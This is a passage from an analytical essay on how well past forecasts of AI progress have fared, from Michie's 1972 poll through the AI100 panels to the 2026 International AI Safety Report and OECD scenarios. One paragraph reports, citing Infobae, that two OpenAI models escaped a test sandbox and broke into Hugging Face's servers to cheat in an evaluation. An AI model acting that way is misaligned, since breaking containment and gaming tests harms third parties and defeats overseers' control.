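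The officials gave two reasons for their 2016 forecast that general AI was at least decades away. Researchers had tried for many decades to reach it by expanding narrow systems and had made little headway, and experts in private companies agreed that it was far off. But the past failures involved methods that were about to change, and experts agreed less than the officials suggested. The officials themselves cited a survey in which half the researchers thought human-level AI at least 50 per cent likely by 2040. That is 24 years after the report, so the survey and the forecast are just compatible, but "at least decades" excludes the view of researchers who expected it sooner.

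"Decades" must mean at least two, so the forecast runs to 2036 and cannot be judged yet. The systems of 2026 did not meet the officials' definition. Stanford HAI reports that AI reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 mathematics olympiad, while a leading system read clocks correctly only 50.1 per cent of the time, against 90.1 per cent for people. The officials' description of a chasm has held up less well than their date, because they did not allow for systems that handle many kinds of task, some very well and some badly. Such systems were in everyday use within seven years.

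The officials also argued that long-term worries about superintelligent machines should have little influence on current policy. Whether or not the worries were justified, they said, the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near term: deal with existing problems of security, privacy and safety, and fund research on the longer-term ones. This reasoning works for measures that a government can introduce quickly, but not for those that take ten years to put in place, such as a treaty or an inspectorate with trained staff, because the right time to start them depends on when the danger will come.

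The most useful part of the report was its advice on which signs of progress to watch for. The officials asked researchers how a government could tell that general AI was approaching. Some said the sign would be a single system succeeding at broader, less structured tasks. Others expected researchers to unify AI's separate methods or to solve particular problems such as transfer learning, which means using what a system learned on one task to do another. The officials recommended that a government group monitor such milestones and report on them to senior leaders.

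One of the milestones listed in 2016 appeared in less than four years. In May 2020 the American company OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model (a program that learns to predict the next word of a text). Given a few examples of a new task in plain English, GPT-3 could often do it correctly without further training. An official who had kept the list would have had good reason to reconsider the forecast date.

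### JASON's advice to the Defense Department

JASON is a group of independent scientists, mostly academics, who have advised the US government on defence and other technical matters since 1960. In January 2017 it gave the Defense Department's research and engineering office a study called *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence Relevant to DoD*.

JASON described artificial general intelligence as a small research area within AI that aimed to build machines able to do any task a human might do. It did not forecast when this would be achieved. It judged that the area was not advancing rapidly and advised the Department of Defense to keep its spending there modest. It thought AI that augments human abilities was much more promising and deserved significant support.

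The group reasoned that in 2016 few people worked on general intelligence, they had little money, and their fame with futurists and the public was out of proportion to their success. The rapid progress was in deep learning, which trains networks of many layers of simulated nerve cells. It depended on fast graphics chips and large collections of labelled examples, and each system did a specific task. JASON added that most computer scientists thought claims of a threat to human existence were "at best uninformed", because the predictions were based on the small area of general intelligence research.

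JASON's description of the field was fair, but it was a poor guide to where general systems would come from, because JASON had counted the people who described their work as general AI. In June 2017, five months after JASON's report, Google researchers published the transformer, a network design that they tested mainly on machine translation. Language models built on this design became the general-purpose systems of the 2020s. They learned mostly from unlabelled text, which removed much of the need for labelled examples. Translation research, which ALPAC had judged a bad investment for three government agencies, became one of the routes to general-purpose AI.

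The advice probably did the Defense Department little harm. JASON also told it to follow and fund the fastest-moving parts of AI, including deep learning, and an official who did so would have come across the transformer anyway. JASON's warning about reliability has held up better than its view of general intelligence. A deep network contains millions or billions of learned numbers, and JASON doubted that engineers could check one with the methods they use for ordinary software.

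### Three AI100 panels on the same points

The first AI100 panel had 17 members and was chaired by Peter Stone, a robotics researcher at the University of Texas at Austin. *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* came out in September 2016, a month before the White House report, and described how AI might affect a typical North American city by 2030. The second panel, also of 17 members, was chaired by Michael Littman of Brown University and published *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* in September 2021. It was the first to work through the standing questions, one of which is about the prospects for more general AI. The 2016 panel had a different brief, so its views on this question have to be inferred from its remarks on particular uses of AI.

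According to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, the third panel had 12 members, including the AI researchers Peter Norvig, Toby Walsh and Sara Hooker. Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford chaired it. The title of the panel's report, *AI Goes Mainstream*, matches his statement that general-purpose tools had gone since 2021 "from being a point of speculation to an everyday reality".

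| Point | 2016 | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General AI | Existing systems are highly tailored; machines with lasting goals of their own are unlikely in the near future | Still far off, with important progress on three abilities | General-purpose tools are in everyday use |
| Language | Becoming routine for widely used languages; research is moving towards dialogue | Language models can power translation, writing aids and chatbots but lack deep understanding | Generative AI is transforming creative work and software |
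| Common sense | No section of its own | Among the abilities that general AI still needs | Not among the 12 main findings |
| Robots | Narrow uses only, because reliable machinery is expensive | Consistent progress, but physical surroundings still limit what robots can do | Not among the 12 main findings, apart from military AI |
| Understanding people | More research on systems that model the people they deal with | Machines can help with care, but nobody can program respect and dignity | Chatbots and toys simulate affection, often without adequate safeguards |

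The 2016 panel wrote about general AI that each application typically needed years of focused research and its own careful construction. It found no machines with self-sustaining long-term goals and intent, thought such machines were unlikely to be developed in the near future, and saw no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind.

The 2021 panel still distinguished narrow from general AI and called every leading application narrow, but it identified three abilities that were bringing general AI closer. Systems could learn without labelled examples, a single system could learn to solve problems from many domains without extensive retraining, and systems were getting better at applying knowledge from one task to another. The panel also named the transformer as the usual design for language systems. It had therefore identified the right developments a year before most people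 had heard of them, but it gave no date or probability for what they might produce.

By 2026, general-purpose systems had arrived. According to Smith, the panel's second main finding was that AI is already transforming the creative industries, mathematics and software development, which people had believed to be beyond its reach. She also reports that the panel considered the pace of the past five years unprecedented. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) summarises the third AI100 report as describing a technology that "has outrun both expectations and governance".

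The answers on robots changed much less. The 2016 panel expected special-purpose machines to deliver packages and clean offices, and expected expensive hardware to limit robots to narrowly defined jobs for the foreseeable future. The 2021 panel reported that agile robots were on sale for homes and factories, but thought their physical surroundings kept them from using all the advances in AI. None of the 12 findings in Smith's 2026 list concerns robots in homes or mentions common sense. These omissions are weak evidence about progress on either subject, because a panel can leave a subject out of its main findings when little has happened or when other subjects seem more urgent.

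Lighthill had doubted that a machine without feelings could deal with people effectively. The 2021 panel considered machines that remind patients to take medicine, keep lonely people company or help veterans with trauma. It objected that good care requires respect and dignity, which nobody knows how to write into a program. The 2026 panel was more worried about the effects of machines that seem to care. According to Infobae, the panel cited an experiment in which people talked to an AI designed to agree with them. They became less willing to resolve conflicts and more certain that they were right, and they preferred the answers that had this effect.

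Both revisions on general AI, from 2016 to 2021 and from 2021 to 2026, were toward faster progress. If panels were unbiased, each revision would be as likely to go up as down, so two upward revisions in a row would happen by chance one time in four. The pattern is consistent with expert panels being habitually too cautious about AI, but it is too weak to show that they are.

### Which statements generative models overtook, and how soon

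The 2016 statement that each AI application needed separate construction was out of date by May 2020, three years and eight months later, when OpenAI introduced GPT-3. Users got this one model to translate, answer questions and write simple computer code by describing the task or giving a few examples. It did many of these tasks worse than specialised systems, but nobody had spent years building it for each one.

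The 2021 report became outdated faster. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, a little over 14 months after the report, and by one widely repeated estimate it had 100 million users within two months. Infobae reports that the 2026 panel admits its predecessors did not foresee ChatGPT. The 2021 panel had listed chatbots among the uses of language models, but it did not expect that one chatbot would serve for homework, programming, letters and conversation, or that the public would adopt it almost immediately.

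The 2021 panel also named independent mathematical discovery as an open challenge. A little over two years later, in December 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind reported that a language model, paired with a program that checked its suggestions, had found larger solutions to a long-studied problem in combinatorics than mathematicians had known.

The 2021 panel said that language models lack deep understanding, and that this fundamentally limits their usefulness in many sensitive applications. This claim is harder to assess. Many people now use such models for medical and legal questions, so the limit did not prevent use. But researchers still disagree about whether the models understand what they write, and a mistaken diagnosis can be as serious as it was in 2021. Because "many" and "sensitive" are vague, both sides can cite the panel's statement in support of their view.

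The 2016 panel offered the reassurance that machines lacked self-sustaining long-term goals, and this still partly holds. According to Infobae's account of the third report, in July 2026 two OpenAI models left the isolated environment where the company was testing their hacking ability and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat in the evaluation. Nobody had told them to do this. They were still pursuing a task that people had set, so they did not show self-sustaining long-term goals. But they attacked a company without such goals, so the lack of them is less reassuring than the 2016 panel suggested. Smith reports that the third panel concluded that risks once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging.

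The 2016 panel underestimated software that works with text, but it was too optimistic about transport and expected autonomous vehicles to be commonplace soon. Driverless taxis carried passengers in several American cities by 2025, though most Americans had never ridden in one. The panel overestimated machines that have to move safely among people, although a roboticist chaired it.

### What the panels could have known

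In September 2016 the evidence supported cautious forecasts. In a contest that July, programs had to work out what pronouns referred to in sentences such as "The trophy would not fit in the suitcase because it was too big." Deciding whether "it" means the trophy or the suitcase takes the same kind of knowledge as Bar-Hillel's "pen" example. People answer about 90 per cent of such questions correctly. The best program scored 58 per cent, and guessing would have scored about 45. No system of the time could hold a useful conversation on any subject a user chose, and nothing in the published record suggested that one would within six years.

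By 2021 the evidence on whether language models understood language was mixed. Brown, Mann, Ryder and colleagues (2020) reported in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that GPT-3 correctly answered almost 90 per cent of a set of questions like the one about the trophy, but they also found 132 of the 273 questions in its training data. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it scored 49.4 per cent, no better than chance. Given a few examples, it added two-digit numbers almost without error, three-digit numbers correctly about 80 per cent of the time and five-digit numbers about 10 per cent. The 2021 panel's judgement that language models had no deep understanding was a reasonable description of results like these.

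The panel also wrote too early to see one of the advances that helped make later chatbots useful. In early 2022 OpenAI researchers showed how much a language model improved with further training on people's ratings of its answers. People preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The researchers had already tried the technique on narrower tasks, but the panel finished writing in the summer of 2021 and could not have known how well it would work on ordinary requests.

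The case against the panel is that a strong trend was already visible. In January 2020 another OpenAI group published measurements showing that language models' errors in predicting text fell smoothly as the models, their training data and the computing power grew. GPT-3, more than 100 times the size of the model OpenAI had announced the year before, fitted the trend. Someone who extended the trend would have expected much better models by 2023.

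But the line measured errors in predicting the next word, and nobody knew how far those errors had to fall before an office worker could rely on a model. A careful panel could have said so, forecast with confidence that prediction would improve, and given perhaps a one-in-five chance that a single language system would be in mass use before the next report. Readers could then have learned something about the panel's judgement from the outcome. The panels described the present well and gave good reasons for caution, but they gave no numerical forecasts that would have helped a government prepare for the less likely outcome.

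### The 2026 forecast about scaling

The third panel said that scaling, the method behind the recent advances, is running into limits of data and computing power. Constantin cites a shortage of new, high-quality data and the excessive cost of computing for the largest models. The panel expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and systems that take more time to reason before they answer.

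According to figures that Infobae takes from the report, a leading model cost about $5 million to develop in 2021, and training one cost about $500 million in 2026. That is a hundredfold rise in five years, or about 2.5 times a year, and another five years at the same rate would bring the cost to $50 billion for one model. Few companies could pay that, and the panel says that AI "is not yet paying its way". Spending growth therefore has to slow at some point, unless revenue grows almost as fast.

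Progress will not necessarily slow. A system that reasons for longer uses more computing power on each answer, so part of the cost moves from training to use. A company might pay that cost for a hard scientific problem but not for a routine email. Cheaper chips or a better training method could also let developers keep scaling for less money.

The panel's forecast is difficult to score, partly because it gave no date for the end of scaling. The panel also wrote that, if the current pace is sustained, the next five years should surprise people just as much, and Constantin quotes its warning that the report "will be out of date by the time you read it". A reader could take slower progress as confirming the forecast about scaling and faster progress as confirming the expectation of further surprises.

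The fourth panel, due in 2031, could still test the claim about scaling by comparing that year's best systems with those of 2026 and finding out how much more computing power and data developers had used to train them. The third panel would have been right about where progress would come from if the new systems were far better and had needed only slightly more of both, and wrong if developers had again used a hundred times more and most of the improvement had come from that increase.

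## Polls of researchers and forecasters

A poll records each person's answer separately, so readers can see the spread of opinion that a committee's agreed wording hides. If respondents predict a year, readers can later count how many were wrong.

Poll respondents may have different ideas of what "human-level" means, and the people who reply may differ from those who don't. Unlike a committee's text, which can explain its reasoning, most polls don't collect reasons, so when a forecast fails, nobody can tell which part of the reasoning was mistaken.

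### Michie's poll of 1972

Donald Michie, who opposed Lighthill in print and on television, also published the best evidence of what AI researchers expected at the time. *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973) reported a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. They estimated how many years it would take for a computing system to show adult human-level intelligence, for AI to have significant industrial uses, and for AI and brain research to have useful exchanges.

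According to *Michie Survey*, a summary by AI Impacts, a research group that studies forecasts about AI, the answers on human-level intelligence split roughly three ways, into 20 years, 50 years and longer than that. By 2015, only the predictions of 20 years or less had expired. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, found that almost three-quarters of the predictions had not yet been shown wrong, so a little over a quarter of respondents had expected human-level machines by 1992.

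The poll is a useful check on Lighthill's forecast, made the same year, that general learning systems would not arrive before 2000. Respondents who answered 50 years or more also expected no human-level system by then, so most of the specialists shared his pessimism about the rest of the century, and the optimists whose letters he quoted were in a minority. The poll therefore supports his forecast but weakens his picture of an overoptimistic field. The comparison is imperfect, because a system could learn over a large body of knowledge and still fall well short of an adult's abilities.

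Michie did not define adult human level. The same article listed seven abilities that he wanted a minimal working model of intelligence to have, including planning, recovering when a plan fails, accepting new goals and drawing general lessons from past attempts. A poll about these abilities would have been easier to score. The Apollo spacecraft's computer lacked most of them because its programmers had prepared a routine for every probable situation. A machine sent to the tobacconist's would need them, since the stairs might be blocked or the front door locked.

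Michie also did not explain how the 67 people were chosen, and AI Impacts could not establish whether he ran the poll himself. He wrote that there was no objective basis for predicting the rate of progress and that he could only record samples of opinion. The respondents also disagreed about the risk that intelligent machines would ultimately take over human affairs. Of those who answered that question, about half called the risk negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming.

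### The AAAI survey of 2025

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the American society whose earlier panel led to AI100, had a committee of 24 experienced researchers write about 17 topics between summer 2024 and spring 2025, and also surveyed the wider research community (AAAI, 2025). The committee included Eric Horvitz, who had proposed AI100, and the chairs of AI100's first and third panels, so it was not a fully independent check on that programme. Of the survey's 475 respondents, 67 per cent worked mainly in universities and 19 per cent in company research, 53 per cent were in North America, and about a fifth were students.

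The most quoted result is that 76 per cent of respondents thought that scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). The question covered all current approaches, but reporters often narrowed it to language models, as in the headline of The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* and the text of Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*. The narrower version is true, since anyone who doubts that all current approaches together will be enough must also doubt that language models alone will be, but it understates how broad the scepticism was.

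Fortune (2025) contrasted the result with company leaders' predictions, including the view of Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, that human-level AI "could come as early as 2026". The two are logically compatible because the survey question was about a method, not a date, and a researcher can expect scaling to fail but a new method to succeed soon. Judging whether the respondents were right requires agreement on what counts as AGI, how long to wait, and whether a system trained to reason for longer is still a "current approach".

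It is also unclear how many people the 76 per cent represents, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55 per cent chose reasoning, 36 per cent chose *AI Perception vs. Reality*, and 31 per cent chose embodied AI, which covers robots and other systems with bodies. If the share that chose AGI was in that range, the 76 per cent would be about 110 to 200 of the 475 respondents.

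Respondents chose which topics to answer, so the results may overstate support for embodiment, one of Dreyfus's themes. Of those who chose the topic, 75 per cent agreed that embodiment is important for the future of AI research, but 74 per cent also said the topic was relevant to their own work, and AAAI warns of this selection bias. Support among all respondents would be 23 per cent if everyone who skipped the questions disagreed, and 92 per cent if they all agreed.

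Of those who answered on reasoning, 61.8 per cent thought that at least half the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. This may partly explain the scepticism about whether scaling today's learning systems will be enough.

### Polls that ask for a date

AI Impacts runs the largest surveys that ask researchers when they expect AI to reach particular milestones. In October 2023, Korzekwa and colleagues at AI Impacts collected forecasts from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. They compared response rates across groups of researchers and found that most were similar.

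The combined forecast gave a 10 per cent chance that unaided machines would outperform humans in every possible task by 2027, and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. But it put the 50 per cent date for all occupations becoming fully automatable at 2116. A machine that is better than people at every task could presumably do every job, so the two questions are nearly the same. Their answers are 69 years apart, so the wording of the question had a large effect on the dates.

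Opinion can also change quickly. In the 2022 survey, which had 738 respondents, the 50 per cent dates were 2060 for every task and 2164 for every occupation. In the next survey, about a year later, they were 13 and 48 years earlier, at 2047 and 2116. ChatGPT appeared between the two surveys, which probably explains part of the change.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, defines its terms more carefully. It repeatedly surveys the same panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually accurate record on earlier questions about world events). It also collects the reasons for their answers, which had reached 1.7 million words by the time *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) described the project.

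*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey run from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a system on sale that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. If that happened, the median year was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 per cent, with a median year of 2047.

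The experts' 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2050 applies only if AGI arrives this century. They put the chance of that at 80 per cent, so the overall chance by 2050 is 40 per cent. The overall chance reaches 50 per cent at around 2057, when the conditional chance is 62.5 per cent (50 ÷ 80), about halfway between the 2050 and 2065 figures. This is approximate, because the medians of several answers do not combine exactly.

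An earlier question to the same panel shows that a forecast can be misread even when its terms are carefully defined. On average, the experts expected 23 per cent of the panel to say in 2030 that AI had followed a scenario of rapid progress. The institute's own paper reported this as a 23 per cent chance that the scenario would happen, and Wladawsky-Berger (2025) later did the same. But an expert who was sure of rapid progress and expected most colleagues to deny it could also have answered 23 per cent. The institute has since corrected its wording, according to a note in *Introducing LEAP*.

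Experts' forecasts vary widely. Murphy and colleagues attribute roughly half the variation to disagreement between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty. The median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. According to Wladawsky-Berger, the most confident quarter gave 81 per cent and the least confident quarter 30 per cent.

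### How short-range forecasts have fared

In November and December 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert forecast that the best score on the hard problems would be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Within weeks of the survey closing, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent.

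However, the test was small. According to a note below the institute's article, the hard set had 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The forecast of 14 per cent amounts to about two problems, so it was too low by about three. A model that solves 14 per cent of such problems on average would solve five or more out of 15 about one time in 20. But the forecast was for the best score by any model, and the chance that at least one of four equally able models would score that high is nearly one in five. Before GPT-5.2, the four leading models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones.

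The problems also change over time. GPT-5.2's score was for the set from the third quarter of 2025, and the same model might score lower on the next set, since later sets may be harder. The score is therefore a poor measure of how far programming ability has advanced. The 2026 forecast is still wrong, because the institute will count the best score and has said that the result can't now fall below 33 per cent.

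A second forecast also nearly came true early. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of software task that a system completes 80 per cent of the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. The panel's median expert expected this length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

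The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament provides a longer record, with forecasts from 169 experts and superforecasters on 172 questions, 38 of which have now resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the outcomes on AI with the probabilities that participants had given them.

| Result that occurred | Experts in the subject | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
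| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions on many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the mathematics olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Four surprises in the same direction are weaker evidence against the forecasters than they seem, because the same advances in language models caused all four. But a government that relied on the superforecasters would have been badly unprepared for those advances. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters were no more accurate than a rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's answers was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but no more accurate than the trend rule.

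Forecasters who expected fast progress predicted benchmark results more accurately. Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by the publication AI Digest. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared the survey's median forecasts with the results.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
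|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (1 = human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, computer security contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple office tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

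Most of these respondents found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter and social media, so they do not represent AI researchers. Their success also does not show that their long-range views are right. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later. The revenue forecast was low partly because the survey gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. Epoch AI estimates the true figure at about $6.4 billion, but even tripling that gives $19.2 billion.

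### Forecasts that came too early

Forecasters have also expected too much, particularly over long periods. Open Philanthropy (2016) cites the roboticist Hans Moravec's claim that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade. The quarter of Michie's respondents who answered 20 years or less had been proved wrong by 1992. The middle answer in his poll was about 50 years, or 2022. ChatGPT came out that November, but few people would have called it the equal of an adult in all areas, so only the respondents who answered "more than 50 years" had clearly not predicted too early a date.

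The dates in later polls have not moved steadily closer either. In the survey that White House officials cited in 2016, half the researchers gave human-level AI at least an even chance of arriving by 2040. AI Impacts' respondents put the even-odds date at 2060 in 2022 and at 2047 a year later. The institute's experts put it at 2050 in 2026, assuming AGI arrives this century. The surveys used different definitions and had different respondents, which accounts for part of the change. Even so, the typical respondent in 2026 placed human-level AI more than two decades away, as the typical respondent had in 1972.

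Forecasters have also been too optimistic about technologies other than AI. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median forecast was that 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide would be captured directly from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the 38 short-range questions and their beliefs about the risk of a global catastrophe by 2100, so accuracy on those questions gives little help in deciding whose long-range forecasts to trust. More of the tournament's questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9 per cent chance and superforecasters 1 per cent.

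## Reports that summarise the evidence for governments

Some recent official reviews draw on polls like these and contain little original research. Their writers collect published studies, judge how far to trust each one, and tell governments what researchers know and what they dispute. ALPAC and Lighthill each reached a verdict that a funder could act on, but the newer reviews describe the present in detail and then offer several possible futures, usually without indicating how likely each one is.

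### The International AI Safety Report

The governments that met at Bletchley Park asked for a shared scientific account of advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning researcher at the Université de Montréal, has led the work. More than 30 people wrote the second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Outside specialists read early drafts, and a full draft then went to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups and a panel of experts nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. The writers decided which comments to accept.

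The nominees gave only technical feedback, so no government could remove a finding it disliked. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that commented. They know their systems better than outsiders do and can correct mistakes, but they also sell them. Bengio and colleagues name the reviewers without listing the changes each one prompted, so readers cannot tell how much influence the companies had. The writers made no policy recommendations. According to their disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of any government, any individual writer or Bengio, who is ultimately responsible for it.

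Bengio and colleagues report both sides when studies conflict, and they call the evidence on AI programming assistants inconclusive. Some researchers found that programmers with AI assistants finish certain tasks 20 to 30 per cent faster. Others found that AI slowed experienced programmers by 19 per cent on complex tasks, although the programmers believed it was helping. Reporting both findings is more accurate than choosing one, but it leaves officials to work out which study's conditions are closer to those in their own office.

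### Weaknesses at the end of 2025

The report describes the abilities of AI systems as "jagged", meaning that a system may do a hard task well and fail at an easier one. In the year that AI reached gold-medal standard at the mathematics olympiad, leading systems still had trouble counting objects in an image, reasoning about physical space and recovering from basic errors in long tasks. A pop-up advertisement could derail an AI agent (a system that pursues a goal by using tools such as a web browser). Irrelevant information in a mathematics problem could sharply reduce a system's accuracy. In one study, AI models correctly answered 79 per cent of questions about everyday American culture but only 12 per cent of those about Ethiopian culture.

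AI systems had particular trouble with long tasks. The best systems completed about half of the software tasks that took a skilled person a little over two hours, but fewer than a quarter of those that took four hours. They completed 80 per cent of tasks that took a skilled person about 25 minutes.

Bengio and colleagues also list tasks that, in their words, "most experts agree" general-purpose AI cannot perform:

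- carrying out projects of several days independently
- producing text without false statements, with very high reliability
- useful robot work such as housework
- mathematics and science problems that need new insight or long chains of combined reasoning
- performing as well in languages with little online text as in English

They cite no poll to support the claim that most experts agree. The first and third items would be fairly easy to check later, because an observer can watch a system finish a four-day project or clean a kitchen. The second sets no threshold for reliability, so critics could always ask for more. The fourth depends on what counts as new insight, and mathematicians may disagree about that even when they agree that a proof is correct.

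All five are worded as assessments of systems that existed in late 2025, but an official planning for 2028 could easily read them as forecasts, as Lighthill's readers could with his remark on handwriting. To guard against this, the report describes itself as a static snapshot of a fast-moving field and treats the years to 2030 separately.

### How the outlook changed between editions

The International AI Safety Report gave much the same outlook in its interim version of May 2024 and its first full edition of January 2025. Experts disagreed about the pace of future progress, which might be slow, rapid or extremely rapid. Two short updates followed in October and November 2025 because the field was moving too fast for a yearly publication.

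In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current trends were consistent with continued improvement. They considered it plausible that progress would slow or plateau by 2030, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically, and found little agreement on which was most likely. The lowest forecast had previously been slow progress, but now it included a possible plateau. Yet by their own account, progress since the first edition had largely matched the rapid trajectories described there. Over about a year, the software tasks that agents could reliably complete had grown from ones that take a programmer under 10 minutes to ones that take about half an hour. Recent speed does not rule out a later plateau, but they had no new evidence of one, and the change mainly widened the range of forecasts.

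They became more specific in other ways. For the first time they included numerical forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute and four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). They also narrowed their scope to emerging risks from the most capable systems, leaving out subjects such as bias, privacy and copyright that the first edition had covered.

### What could slow progress or speed it up

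Bengio and colleagues name several possible bottlenecks for the slower paths, and for most of them they also describe a way round.

One possible limit is data. The public internet holds roughly 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of high-quality text, and developers already train on nearly that much. Video could supply 100 to 1,000 times as many tokens, but a single frame carries less meaning than a paragraph. Models can also write their own training examples in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Creative writing and planning are harder to check, so errors may build up from one generation of models to the next.

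Energy is another possible limit on the growth of AI training. At current growth rates, the largest training runs in 2030 would need 4 to 16 gigawatts of electricity, and the writers judge that American power projects can probably support runs of around 10 gigawatts. They conclude that energy is unlikely to stop growth this decade. That follows if demand falls in the lower or middle part of their range, but not if it reaches 16 gigawatts.

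Chip factories take three to five years to build. Even so, one analysis cited in the report found that chip production could support training runs in 2030 with 100,000 times the computing power used to train GPT-4, the leading language model of 2023. If the current trend continues, training runs that year would use 10,000 times as much as GPT-4.

Money may be the main limit on AI progress. Bengio and colleagues cite projections that the computing for each next-generation training run will cost $1 billion to $10 billion, and they say uncertainty about future investment is a major reason they cannot predict how capable AI will be.

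The case for acceleration is that AI could speed up AI research, which would produce better AI, which would speed up research further. Agents beat human researchers on two-hour research engineering tasks but did worse on eight-hour ones. In a pilot study, experts in AI forecasting gave a median estimate of 20 per cent for the chance that, within the next few years, a two-year period would bring as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median among superforecasters was 8 per cent.

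### The OECD's scenarios

The OECD's experts split the slower path in two, and called all four of the resulting scenarios plausible.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly does many tasks that take people hours, but makes mistakes and needs substantial human support | Speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off at about 500 knots |
| Progress slows | A useful assistant that can carry out longer tasks on a computer but handles physical work only in controlled places | Discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
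| Progress continues | An expert collaborator that completes many month-long professional tasks on a computer | Moore's law, the doubling of computing power on chips about every two years |
| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at cognitive work and pursues broad goals on its own | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

Past technologies have followed each kind of path, but the comparisons don't show which one AI will follow. An engineer who extended the trend in aircraft speeds in 1955 would have wrongly forecast that supersonic airliners would be standard by the 1980s, while a chip engineer who did the same with a trend in 1975 would have been right for decades.

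The OECD also published AI capability indicators in 2025, which rate AI separately on human abilities, including language, social interaction, manipulation and robotic intelligence, on five-level scales. The lowest level describes what AI has long been able to do, and the highest describes performance equivalent to a human's. These ratings are easier to check than a scenario, because a later panel can apply the same descriptions and see whether AI has moved up a level. They can also show that language has improved while manipulation has not, which a phrase like "progress continues" would not distinguish. However, the levels are not equal distances apart, so moving from level 2 to level 3 on two scales need not mean equal progress.

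### The arithmetic of wide ranges

Small uncertainties about yearly growth become large ones over several years. Bengio and colleagues put the growth in computing power for the largest training runs at about five times a year. In one place they wrote that it could grow 125-fold by 2030, and in another roughly 3,000-fold. Both figures follow from the same rate:

5³ = 125, which is three years of growth

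5⁵ = 3,125, which is five years of growth

Officials' expectations would differ by a factor of 25 depending on which one of the two they saw.

Training methods add to the uncertainty. The writers estimate that developers learn to use computing power two to six times more efficiently each year. Over four years, that compounds to between 16 (2⁴) and 1,296 (6⁴) times, so a threefold difference in the yearly rate becomes an 81-fold difference in the result. They also write that progress at the top of this range would reduce the computing needed for a given ability by 10 to 100 times by 2030. But a hundredfold reduction over four years needs a gain of only about 3.2 times a year, well below the top of the range.

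A weakness of the OECD's scenarios for AI progress by 2030 is that one of them will fit reasonably well whatever happens, because progress must stall, slow, continue or accelerate. Giving each scenario a probability would make the set testable. Forecasters often use a Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between each probability and the outcome (1 for the scenario that happened, 0 for the others). Lower scores are better.

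If a panel gave each scenario 25 per cent, its score would be the same whatever happened:

(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75

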